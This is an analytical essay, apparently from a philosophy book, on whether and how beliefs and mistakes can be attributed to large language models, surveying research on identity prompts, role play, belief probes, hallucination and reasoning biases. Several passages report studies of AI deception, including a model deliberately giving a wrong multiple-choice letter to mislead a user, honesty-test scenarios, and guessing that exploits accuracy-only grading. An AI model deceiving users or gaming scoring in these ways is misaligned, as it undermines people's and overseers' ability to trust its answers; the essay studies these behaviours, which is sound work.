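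The results are also compatible with different views of what the students believed. A realist like Fodor could say that each student had a definite belief about which statement was more probable, and that some versions of the question revealed it better than others. Under Dennett's mild realism, there may be no fact about what a student believed if she accepts the conjunction rule, breaks it when ranking Linda's occupations, and would bet differently from how she ranks them. Tversky and Kahneman's own view is closer to Dennett's, because they doubt that people have a coherent set of beliefs which error merely disturbs. Repeating the experiment with more students wouldn't decide between the realist view and Dennett's, since both are compatible with 85 per cent of students giving one answer and 56 per cent placing the matching bet.

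## Large language models: what holds the beliefs

When most of Tversky and Kahneman's students ranked the statements about Linda wrongly, each mistake belonged to one person, whom the psychologists could question again. With a large language model, it is harder to identify what made the mistake. The company that builds the model trains a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then uses the same network in thousands of conversations at once. The network usually writes as a helpful assistant, but it will write as Charles Darwin if asked. A false answer is an error only if something believed it, so an interpreter has to decide what, if anything, holds the belief.

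### One false answer and four possible believers

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, gave Google's model Gemini a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. The prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Suppose a user then asks which model is answering, and the reply is "I am Qwen." The reply is false, but whether it is a mistake depends on the believer:

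| Possible believer | What it plausibly believes | What "I am Qwen" would then be |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | That it is Gemini, as it states in most other conversations | A statement against its own belief, so a pretence or a lie |
| The assistant character | That it is Gemini and has instructions to use another name | Pretence |
| A character called Qwen | That it is Qwen | True within the story |
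| The network within this conversation | That it is Qwen, because the prompt said so | An honest mistake |

The honest mistake is the easiest case for Dennett's interpreter. The system prompt, like the trusted informant Jones, turns out to be wrong, but a sensible agent with no other evidence would believe it.

We can partly test whether the answer is a pretence or a mistake. Someone who is pretending will usually stop if you ask, while someone with a false belief will give it up when shown good evidence against it. Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the Qwen identity in ordinary conversation, but it did when they presented convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen. Prompts like those used to break a model's safety rules also worked. By contrast, when Gemini was playing a part in an obviously artificial scenario, it nearly always went back to being Gemini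 after the message "You can stop roleplaying now."

Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. They think it unlikely that Gemini was only following instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. That isn't decisive, because a model that was only following instructions might treat "pretend" as permission to drop the role and "you are Qwen" as an order to stay in it. Gemini's response to evidence is a better reason to call its answer a mistake.

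### Choosing between the candidates

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several more candidates that philosophers have proposed. David Chalmers gives three reasons against the trained network, which seems the obvious choice. The network in this sense is a mathematical function, which does nothing until a computer runs it. It stays the same during a conversation, whereas a person changes when they learn something. And its behaviour varies so much between conversations that no single set of beliefs describes it well.

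The computer is also a poor candidate for what holds the beliefs, because a company may process one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and one chip can work on several conversations at once. Many philosophers therefore favour the *virtual instance*, which is the network as it runs within a single conversation, whatever hardware it uses. Chalmers prefers the whole conversation, because a company may switch from one model to another partway through.

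Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. He argues that the lasting partner users seem to be talking to is an illusion, because almost nothing connects one step of a conversation to the next except the transcript and the unchanging weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also keeps the intermediate results of its earlier calculations and draws on them as it writes. In one experiment, Anthropic's model Claude had to find a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Researchers found activity representing "rabbit" before Claude had written any of the next line, which ended with that word. If another model had taken over halfway through the line, it would have received only the words written so far, without the plan. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that a conversation involving two models contains two minds, if it contains any.

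Beckmann and Butlin add characters to the list of candidates, because the character can change during a conversation while the model stays the same. Researchers have found directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits, including one that runs from the helpful assistant to stranger figures such as ghosts and demons. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which a model had drifted into presenting itself as a conscious being. Without changing the transcript, they shifted the stored results for the model's own words slightly towards the assistant end of this direction. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unaltered version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered version called itself a language model every time. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but the result is hard to reconcile with Birch's view that little besides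 the transcript connects the model's processing steps.

An interpreter can choose different candidates for different purposes. If a model names the wrong capital of a country in nearly every new conversation, it makes sense to attribute the error to the trained network, since those conversations all share it. The claim "I am Qwen" depends on one system prompt, so the network within that conversation is the better choice. If the false claims appear only when the model is playing Darwin, the interpreter should suspect that they belong to the character.

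### Error, pretence and deception

Someone who says something false is mistaken if she believes it. If she disbelieves it, she is pretending when she expects her audience to treat it as fiction and deceiving them when she wants them to believe it. To tell these cases apart, an interpreter needs to know what she believes and what she is trying to do.

Smith and colleagues explain why it is harder to attribute beliefs to a language model than to an animal. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. With an animal, we can usually assume an interest in food, safety, fighting or mating, and infer its beliefs from what it does. Nobody is sure what goals a language model has, if any, so we have less help in working out its beliefs and desires when each depends on the other. If the model only converses, we also have no actions to compare with its words.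 When it contradicts itself, we have no obvious way to tell which statement it believes.

A description of a situation can also work as an instruction. In one scenario from a published honesty test, the system prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the facility was completely secure, which the test would count as dishonest. But it also described its rigid posture and the "mask of professional calm" on its face, which suggests that it was writing fiction rather than lying. Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini to guess the job of the person most likely to write such prompts, and it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have prompted this suspicion, so the guess doesn't show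 how Gemini interpreted the scenario while it was playing the agent.

In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, claims to be building a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. A wrong letter looks like a deliberate lie to prevent harm. Google's smaller model Gemma often gave a wrong letter, then said it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma wanted to refuse but had also been told to answer with a letter, so it compromised. They acknowledge that Gemma may instead have been trying to deceive the user and couldn't stop itself from adding the explanation.

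A reply that reliably misleads people may involve no intention to mislead. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding only to the name. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary what Alice knows and see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

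The reasoning a model writes out before answering is useful when it contains a plan to mislead, but it isn't always a faithful record. Developers can also train a model on documents that present a falsehood as fact, but they still have to check whether the model believes it. These difficulties affect the study of error as much as the study of deception. A researcher who takes the secret agent's reply at face value will record a false belief about the documents, when possibly nothing held that belief.

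### Is predicting well enough for belief?

The argument so far assumes that something in a language model can have beliefs. Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's view that successful prediction is enough for attributing them. In their everyday example, a programmer notices that Gemini "thinks" a project uses one software tool when the project uses another. The programmer adds a line to the prompt and expects better answers. This is the first of Dennett's revisions, and it usually works. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay in memory of Dennett, argues that researchers already describe their experiments in this vocabulary and that the intentional stance is the best tool available for explaining what language models do.

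In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) points out that explanations by belief and desire rely on unstated generalisations, such as that people tend to do what they think will satisfy their desires. For such explanations to succeed in predicting what a model does, its behaviour has to fit these generalisations, and a habit of writing "I believe" is not enough.

A familiar objection to Dennett's view involves a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table. Smith and colleagues imagine filling such a table with a language model's answers. An observer could predict the machine's replies as well as the model's, so by Dennett's test the machine would seem to have the same beliefs as the model, a conclusion many people find absurd.

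List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, avoids this result by making a weaker claim. He treats the usefulness of the intentional stance as *evidence* that a system is an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, even though some people with licences drive badly. We could then accept that the table is predictable and still deny that it is an agent after looking inside it. List attributes agency to the whole running system, not the computer it runs on, so a phone doesn't become an agent by running an app.

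List also answers the objection that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together according to statistical patterns. A system trained only to predict text might still develop internal states that function as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict what people write about the world. Experiments are needed to establish whether this has happened. One experiment used a small network trained only to predict legal moves in Othello. The network developed an internal record of the board, and when researchers altered that record, the moves it predicted changed.

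That experiment appears in a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, but the review's conclusion is more sceptical. On their reading, taking the intentional stance towards a system implies nothing about what the system is really like. They warn that people readily attribute minds to anything that talks, as users of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, did in the 1960s. They find no strong evidence that language models have the intentions we attribute to them.

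The warning about ELIZA is fair, because feeling that something understands us is not the same as successfully predicting its behaviour. But Freire and colleagues' reading of Dennett fits his 1971 discussion of a chess computer better than his later mild realism. If the intentional stance predicts a model's behaviour well, Dennett would count that as a discovery about the model.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a language model's beliefs exist only in the user's interpretation, because the only events inside the machine are electronic and a description of these is complete. The same argument would apply to people, since a description of a brain as cells and chemical signals could be just as complete, yet Worden doesn't conclude that people have no beliefs. Dennett imagines Martians who could predict every movement on Wall Street from physics, and argues that they would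 still miss patterns in the brokers' behavior that can be seen only by treating the brokers as having beliefs and desires.

Worden has a better argument about conversation. People who talk to each other keep track of shared facts, such as who "he" is and whether they are discussing history or telling a fairy tale. Worden thinks that language models have only patterns of words, and can therefore switch from one set of apparent facts to another mid-sentence. If they did this all the time, attributing beliefs to them would be useless for prediction. Researchers can test whether they do by observing the models' behaviour.

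### Role play and counterfeit people

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues proposed in 2023 understanding a chatbot's conversation as role play. The network can produce a vast range of characters, and the conversation so far determines which one it produces. When the assistant writes "I'm worried about your deadline", we can follow what the character means without supposing that anything is worried. Freire and colleagues recommend this account because it lets people describe humanlike conversation without attributing a human inner life to the machine.

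The account works well for the secret agent but is less helpful when everything a model writes is role play, because an interpreter still has to distinguish the assistant's mistakes from its fictions. Beckmann and Butlin also think the original version treated the characters as too fleeting. Companies train their models to return to one assistant with stable values. Training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can produce another recurring character that behaves badly in unrelated conversations. An interpreter can predict what such characters will do in new situations, which is Dennett's reason for attributing beliefs.

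Dennett wrote about language models in *The Atlantic* in 2023. In the passages that Crooked Timber (2023) quotes, he compared AI systems that pass for human to counterfeit money, which destroys the trust that trade depends on. He feared that "counterfeit people" would damage our ability to reason with one another, and he linked this danger to our natural inclination to take the intentional stance.

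This surprised some of his readers. One, commenting on Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, pointed out that an advanced AI is a believer if it behaves like one, according to Dennett's earlier theory. Another noted that the fakes are dangerous because treating them as people is useful to somebody. But the warning and the theory are compatible. Dennett had attributed beliefs to chess computers for fifty years without calling them people. A machine can have beliefs about a user's bank account and still be a counterfeit person if the user thinks it is a human friend.

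### Do the beliefs fit together?

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a patient has kidney disease. She should order a test if her instructions are to test anyone whose risk is above a third. She should also order it if missing a case is twice as bad as testing a healthy patient, or if testing is a bet in which she gains two points when the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. These three cases are the same decision for someone who cares only about the average result.

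Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used such decisions to find out whether one belief could account for many of a model's answers. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three subjects: kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, with the stakes described in different ways. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, represents the model's degree of belief in each case. In a simple form of their formula, the probability of choosing to act is

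*P*(act) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*b*(*L*(*z*) − *L*(*t*))</sup>), where *L*(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)),

*t* is the level of belief at which the model is as likely to act as not, and *b* measures how sharply its choices change around that level. If *t* is 1/3 and *b* is 5, a model with a belief of 0.40 will order the test 81 per cent of the time, and one with a belief of 0.25 will order it 12 per cent.

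Researchers estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse and were more affected by wording. For example, they often needed a stronger belief to act when the decision was described as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

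This is good evidence that capable models don't switch at random between sets of apparent facts. The inferred belief also passes the lectern test, because it predicts answers the observer hasn't seen, including decisions in a subject the researchers hadn't used to fit the formula. The result doesn't show that the beliefs are true, since a model could be consistently wrong about kidney disease. And the "decisions" were written answers, with no patient to test, so the experiment only partly meets Smith and colleagues' demand for actions to compare with words.

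Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times before answering. About half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. The trained network therefore has something like a general opinion, but the network within one conversation can reason its way to a different one. An interpreter who wants to predict the next answer should usually use evidence from the same conversation.

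### Do they last?

A model may seem to hold a belief firmly but abandon it when another statement is added to the context. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, describe a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but whose belief about Oslo is more fragile because it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. They measured this fragility with a *probe*, a small program trained to detect from a network's internal activity whether the network treats a statement as true. They prefaced each belief with "Given" and another statement that the model didn't reject, then counted how often the model still held the belief.

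In the typical model, beliefs about where cities are survived 88 per cent of these additions on average, compared with 74 per cent for the meanings of words and 71 per cent for the uses of medicines. The model's confidence in a statement explained less than half of the differences in stability. Dies and colleagues then repeatedly challenged the models in conversation. Among beliefs that the models held equally strongly, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 83.3 per cent of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The stability measure therefore helps predict behaviour in ways that confidence alone does not.

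Long conversations can have a much larger effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma scripts of conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one script, an AI talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. After this script, Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. A probe showed the same change inside the network, where the false answers about chakras were now represented as true.

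Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, think role play explains Gemma's apparent false beliefs about chakras better than a real change of belief does. When they used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. That fits an actor reading both parts better than someone sincerely changing her mind every time she speaks. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations, even on similar subjects, which suggests that the effect depends on the part the model seems to have been playing. The experiment also shows that a probe can't settle what a model believes, because the readings may follow the part the model is playing.

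Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, combined probes with questioning. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters, including Darwin, and had it assert false beliefs of the time, such as that light travels through a substance called the aether. When they replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," the model defended these claims only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for true claims that the character would also have accepted. It often backed down while staying in the character's voice. When a later question depended on the false claim, the model reasoned from it 35 per cent of the time. The probe readings hardly changed.

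More thorough training, in which the model also learns to reflect on itself as the character, produced very different results. The model defended the character's false claims 62 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 70 per cent of the time, and the probe readings moved somewhat further towards "true". The probe readings shifted most in models that had become broadly malicious after training on bad medical advice. These models defended false claims 56 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 82 per cent of the time, but the two sets of percentages aren't strictly comparable because the claims were different, many of them about historical atrocities.

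Sticking to a claim when someone mentions unnamed experts isn't a sign of good reasoning, and the malicious models defended ordinary truths less often than their falsehoods. But using a claim to answer further questions is much of what Dennett means by believing it. A model that has only learned to talk like Darwin is probably pretending when it says the aether exists, whereas a model with the deeper training comes much closer to being mistaken about it.

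## Systematic errors of fact and reasoning in language models

A language model gives most of its false answers as the ordinary assistant, not while playing a character. An interpreter can treat these answers as mistakes and ask what would predict the next one. The model may lack some information, have a goal other than answering correctly, or reason badly in a way that the interpreter can specify. Or its training may have left it with a tendency that no belief or goal explains, in which case the interpreter has to take the design stance. The explanation that predicts best is different for confident guesses, mistakes on unusual tasks and biases that resemble people's.

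### Asking the same question thirty times

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently in two new conversations. Researchers can therefore test whether an error is systematic by asking a question many times, each time in a new conversation, because the model, unlike a person, does not remember its earlier attempts.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors in this way into a systematic part and scatter. The simplest version of the method uses a question with a numerical answer. The *bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. Together they account for the whole error:

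average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct answer is 100, and three models each answer four times:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110, 110, 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 102, 114, 102, 114 | 108 | 64 | 36 | 100 |

All three models have the same average squared error. One always answers 110, so its error is entirely systematic and an interpreter can predict its next answer. Another alternates between 90 and 110, so it has no bias, and averaging its answers would give the correct value, 100. Scatter makes up 36 per cent of the third model's squared error, and bias makes up the rest.

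Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 answers to most questions and applied the same idea to multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the options. Scatter made up more of the error on questions that models reasoned about for longer, partly because those questions were harder. But longer attempts at the same question also had more scatter than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. On easy questions, scatter made up a smaller share of the error in larger models. On the hardest questions, that share tended to rise with model size, though the trend was noisy.

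Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that this measure sometimes gives counterintuitive results. If a right answer to a yes-or-no question scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, a model that is right nine times in ten has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so variance makes up 90 per cent of its error. A model that is wrong nine times in ten is equally consistent and has the same variance, but its squared bias is 0.81, so variance makes up only 10 per cent of its error. A rising share of variance may therefore mean only that a model has got rid of most of its systematic errors.

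A model's answers can also scatter without any error on its part, because the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues mention an experiment in which models had to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose it every time. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 questions that were meant to be clear and to have either high stakes or an obviously better answer, such as whether someone who has had four beers may drive home. They asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each question 20 times. The models rarely contradicted themselves and gave a single consistent position on between 71 and 94 per cent of the questions.

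A version of GPT-4.1 further trained on insecure computer code gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked 20 times who it was, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same account every time. Attributing a lasting belief about its identity to the retrained model would do very little to predict its answers.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn. An interpreter who had seen the first two answers could have predicted that the model would give a date on the third attempt, but not which date. Its readiness to give a date therefore looks systematic.

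Missing information explains why the dates were wrong but not why the model gave dates anyway, since a person who lacks the information can say so. Kalai and colleagues explain these two failures separately.

Kalai and colleagues trace the wrong birthdays that language models give to the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. A network can learn spelling from examples because it follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them. The paper compares writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. A network that predicts text well could do the sorting by accepting the statements to which it gives a high probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that when a network writes statements of a certain kind, its error rate will be at least about twice its error rate in sorting them, provided its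 probabilities roughly match how often things occur in the training text.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the result predicts a minimum error rate. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a network that has just finished this stage should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many don't appear at all, much as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species can expect to find many more. Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text mentions them often.

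Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of being right. A guess earns 0.4 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, a guess earns

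0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4

and the model should abstain. In general, if a wrong answer costs *L* points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75 per cent for a penalty of 3. Without a penalty, guessing pays however small the chance. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit.

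The way wrong answers are scored can change which model ranks higher. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave two OpenAI models 4,326 factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions, and got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong. The usual grading counts only right answers, so it ranks o4-mini higher. If a wrong answer scored −1 and a declined question 0, o4-mini would average −0.56 a question and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

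This argument doesn't cover every confident falsehood. Models often invent books and articles, although real publications tend to appear in many places and so shouldn't be especially hard to learn. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. They also asked models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, and other models gave answers as high as 7. The question contained all the information needed, but a model receives text in chunks, here something like D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes it harder to count letters. A related model spelled the word out before answering and correctly found one D.

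### Is the guessing rational?

A student guesses sensibly in an exam if she wants marks and knows that wrong answers aren't penalized. We could explain a model's guesses in the same way by attributing a desire for a high score, but the grading argument doesn't assume that the model wants anything or knows how its answers will be scored. If developers keep the versions that score well, and guessing raises the score, they will end up with models that guess. Natural selection could likewise produce an animal that runs from every rustle without estimating the danger.

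A model that guesses to get a high score should guess less when wrong answers are penalized more heavily, but a model with a fixed habit of answering will guess as often as before. The birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave look like the result of habit, because the instruction to answer only if it knew gave it a reason not to guess.

GPT-5-mini behaved much more like a sensible student. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only right answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, the share of questions it declined to answer fell from 63.2 to 1.5 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent. An interpreter who assumed it understood the rules and acted on them would have predicted this.

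They then tested four more capable models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with scoring rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The models may have overestimated how likely they were to be right, which would be a false belief about themselves. Or they may have known that an answer was doubtful and given it anyway, which would be a failure to act on a true belief. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by asking for a probability with every answer. A model has a false belief if it gives 90 per cent to answers that are right half the time, but is ignoring the scoring rule if it gives 50 per cent and still answers.

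The grading argument makes sense of the training, but only changing the rules and watching what the model does can show whether the model is also rational. Newer models seem partly rational, since they adjust to the stakes in the right direction but not far enough.

A model that gives two different birthdays for the same person probably doesn't know the date. Kalai and colleagues therefore had each model answer twice, compare its answers and abstain if they disagreed. GPT-5 wasn't told the scoring rules. With this method, its accuracy, the usual measure, fell from 49 to 42 per cent, but its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

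### Easy ciphers and hard ones

In a shift cipher, the writer moves each letter forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?" Anyone who can decode messages with shifts of 1 and 3 can also decode a shift of 2. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4, then the leading model, decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2.

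GPT-4 had enough information, because the instructions named the shift and included an example. Decoding two of these ciphers and failing at the one between them would also serve no obvious goal. An interpreter could attribute a reasoning defect by saying that GPT-4 could decode only certain shifts. That would be correct, since it also decoded at least half of the sentences with a shift of 13 and almost none with any other shift. But it doesn't explain why those three shifts were different, or predict what else GPT-4 would do badly.

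McCoy and colleagues had predicted the pattern from the way GPT-4 was trained. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in text from the internet. A shift of 1 is the natural one to use when explaining ciphers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. A network that learns by predicting text will have seen many more examples of these three. The same reasoning led McCoy and colleagues to compare common and rare versions of other tasks:

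| Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

The arithmetic in the last row is no harder in the rare version, but the common version is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers provides a check. Writers mention descending order about as often as ascending order, so GPT-4 should do equally well at both. It got 82 per cent right in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order, so reversing an order was not a general weakness.

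The content of the answer mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences but only 13 per cent of sentences whose words were in a jumbled order. When the correct answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", it wrote "Annabeth" and "Prophetic" instead of "Annathon" and "Copyright". McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

*P*(answer given the coded text) ∝ *P*(coded text given the answer) × *P*(answer)

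Only one sentence fits a coded message, so its probability in English should matter only if the system can't decode reliably and so gives some weight to other sentences. Suppose the correct but odd sentence scores 0.6 for fit with the code, and a wrong but ordinary sentence scores 0.1. If the ordinary sentence is 20 times as likely to occur in English, multiplying fit by relative likelihood gives it 2 against 0.6 for the correct sentence, so the system chooses the wrong one.

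Part of the error has a rational explanation, since someone who can barely make out a word in a smudged letter should prefer a common one. But an interpreter can't explain the whole pattern by supposing that GPT-4's goal was to write likely English, because then it would have had no reason to decode any of the jumbled sentences correctly. Nor would that goal explain why it did so much better at a shift of 3 than at a shift of 2 on the same sentences.

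McCoy and colleagues call their method *teleological* because it starts from the problem the system was trained to solve. They compare it to predicting that birds that bury seeds for the winter will have a good memory for places. This is the design stance, and it works here without any description of what happens inside the network. But it doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in the sample of web text they checked. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from that sample.

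OpenAI's next type of model, o1, had extra training in working through a problem before answering. If rare tasks had been hard only for systems trained mainly to predict text, the gap between common and rare tasks should have shrunk. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that most of the gap had closed, but that it reappeared when they made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the letter *i*. When forming acronyms, o1 got 100 per cent right with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters, but used far more text to work out the second kind. The probability of the answer still mattered a great deal, with o1's accuracy at decoding ciphers ranging from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely.

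These percentages are little guide to how often a model from 2026 would fail at a cipher, especially a model that can write and run a short program to decode it, which is the sort of remedy McCoy and colleagues suggested in 2024. Their main claim was only that rare tasks are *harder* than common ones for a language model, not that they are impossible. A model can succeed at a rare task but need more work to do so, as o1 did with acronyms. In 2026, the best evidence that frequency still matters comes from questions of fact. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely confirm the link between false answers and facts that appear only once in the training text.

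### Believable conclusions

Consider two arguments:

- All mammals can fly. Whales are mammals. So whales can fly.
- All cats are animals. Some animals purr. So some cats purr.

The conclusion about whales is false, but it follows from the premises. The conclusion about cats is true but doesn't follow, because the premises leave open whether the animals that purr are cats. People tend to accept arguments like the one about cats and reject arguments like the one about whales. Psychologists call this a *content effect*, because the argument's content influences a judgement that should depend only on its form.

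Language models make the same kind of mistake. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites experiments in which models preferred plausible conclusions whether or not they followed, and in which content affected their answers to Wason's card problem. The premises contain all the information needed for a correct answer, so ignorance can't be the cause. The model might instead be judging whether the conclusion is true rather than whether it follows, which would be like misreading the question about Linda. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a useful comparison between arguments that agree with common sense, arguments that contradict it and arguments about nonsense. When an argument is nonsense, a model that judges only truth has no basis for an answer, but a model that can follow the logic and lets its beliefs interfere should do fairly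 well.

Research on the models' internal workings provides some evidence of interference. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found mechanisms for processing such arguments that respond to logical form whatever the subject, but that are entangled with the models' knowledge of the world. This resembles Sober's picture of a sound mechanism subject to interference. The paper's own system avoids the interference by using a language model only to translate each argument into logical notation. A separate program, which has no information about the argument's subject, then works out whether the conclusion follows.

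### Saving jobs or losing them

Suppose a factory may have to dismiss all 600 of its workers. One plan is certain to save 200 jobs. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving none. A manager could describe the same plans in terms of losses. Under the safe plan 400 people will certainly lose their jobs, and under the risky plan there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will. Although only the wording differs, people often prefer the safe plan when they read about jobs saved and the risky plan when they read about jobs lost, which is called a *framing effect*.

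Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found large framing effects in all six models. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often with the loss wording than with the gain wording. The researchers also gave similar choices to 198 students, who could first open cards with more information about the options. When students had opened no more than one card, the difference was 19 points.

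The models therefore seem more sensitive to wording than the students were, but the comparison is rough. The students all answered the gain questions before the loss questions, and they chose how many cards to open. Those who decided quickly may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The effect was smaller in every model after it had read two cards of information. An interpreter could take this to mean that a model relies on the wording when it has little other information, which would make missing information part of the explanation. But Chandramouli and Gernand point out that most of the cards counted against the risky option and that adding cards also changed the layout of the question, either of which could have reduced the effect.

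Researchers can miss a systematic error if they pool answers to different versions of a question. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models from several companies answered two logically equivalent versions of a question 1,640 times each. They chose option B in 4.3 per cent of answers to one version and 68.8 per cent of answers to the other. Someone who pooled the answers would find that the models chose B 37 per cent of the time and might put the variation down to chance. An observer who separates the two versions can predict the choices much better, like Brown, the gambler who found order in what Jones had dismissed as noise.

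### Do shared errors have shared causes?

Models and people may make these mistakes for different reasons. A person may choose the risky plan because the thought of 400 people losing their jobs is painful. A model could make the same choice because it learned from text in which people made it, or from one of the many accounts of the original psychology experiments. In either case the human bias would be one cause of the model's bias, but the model wouldn't need to share whatever produces the bias in people. Similarly, Dennett's robot Sally produced Mary's actions by quite different computations.

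If errors in language models and people have different causes, the errors themselves should differ in some cases. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports one such difference. Most of the 14 models it tested did better when logic and common sense agreed, as people do. But the models were better at judging an argument's formal structure than the plausibility of its conclusion, while people tend to show the reverse. An interpreter who assumed that the models reasoned like people would have correctly predicted the effect of content but wrongly predicted which kind of judgment the models were better at.

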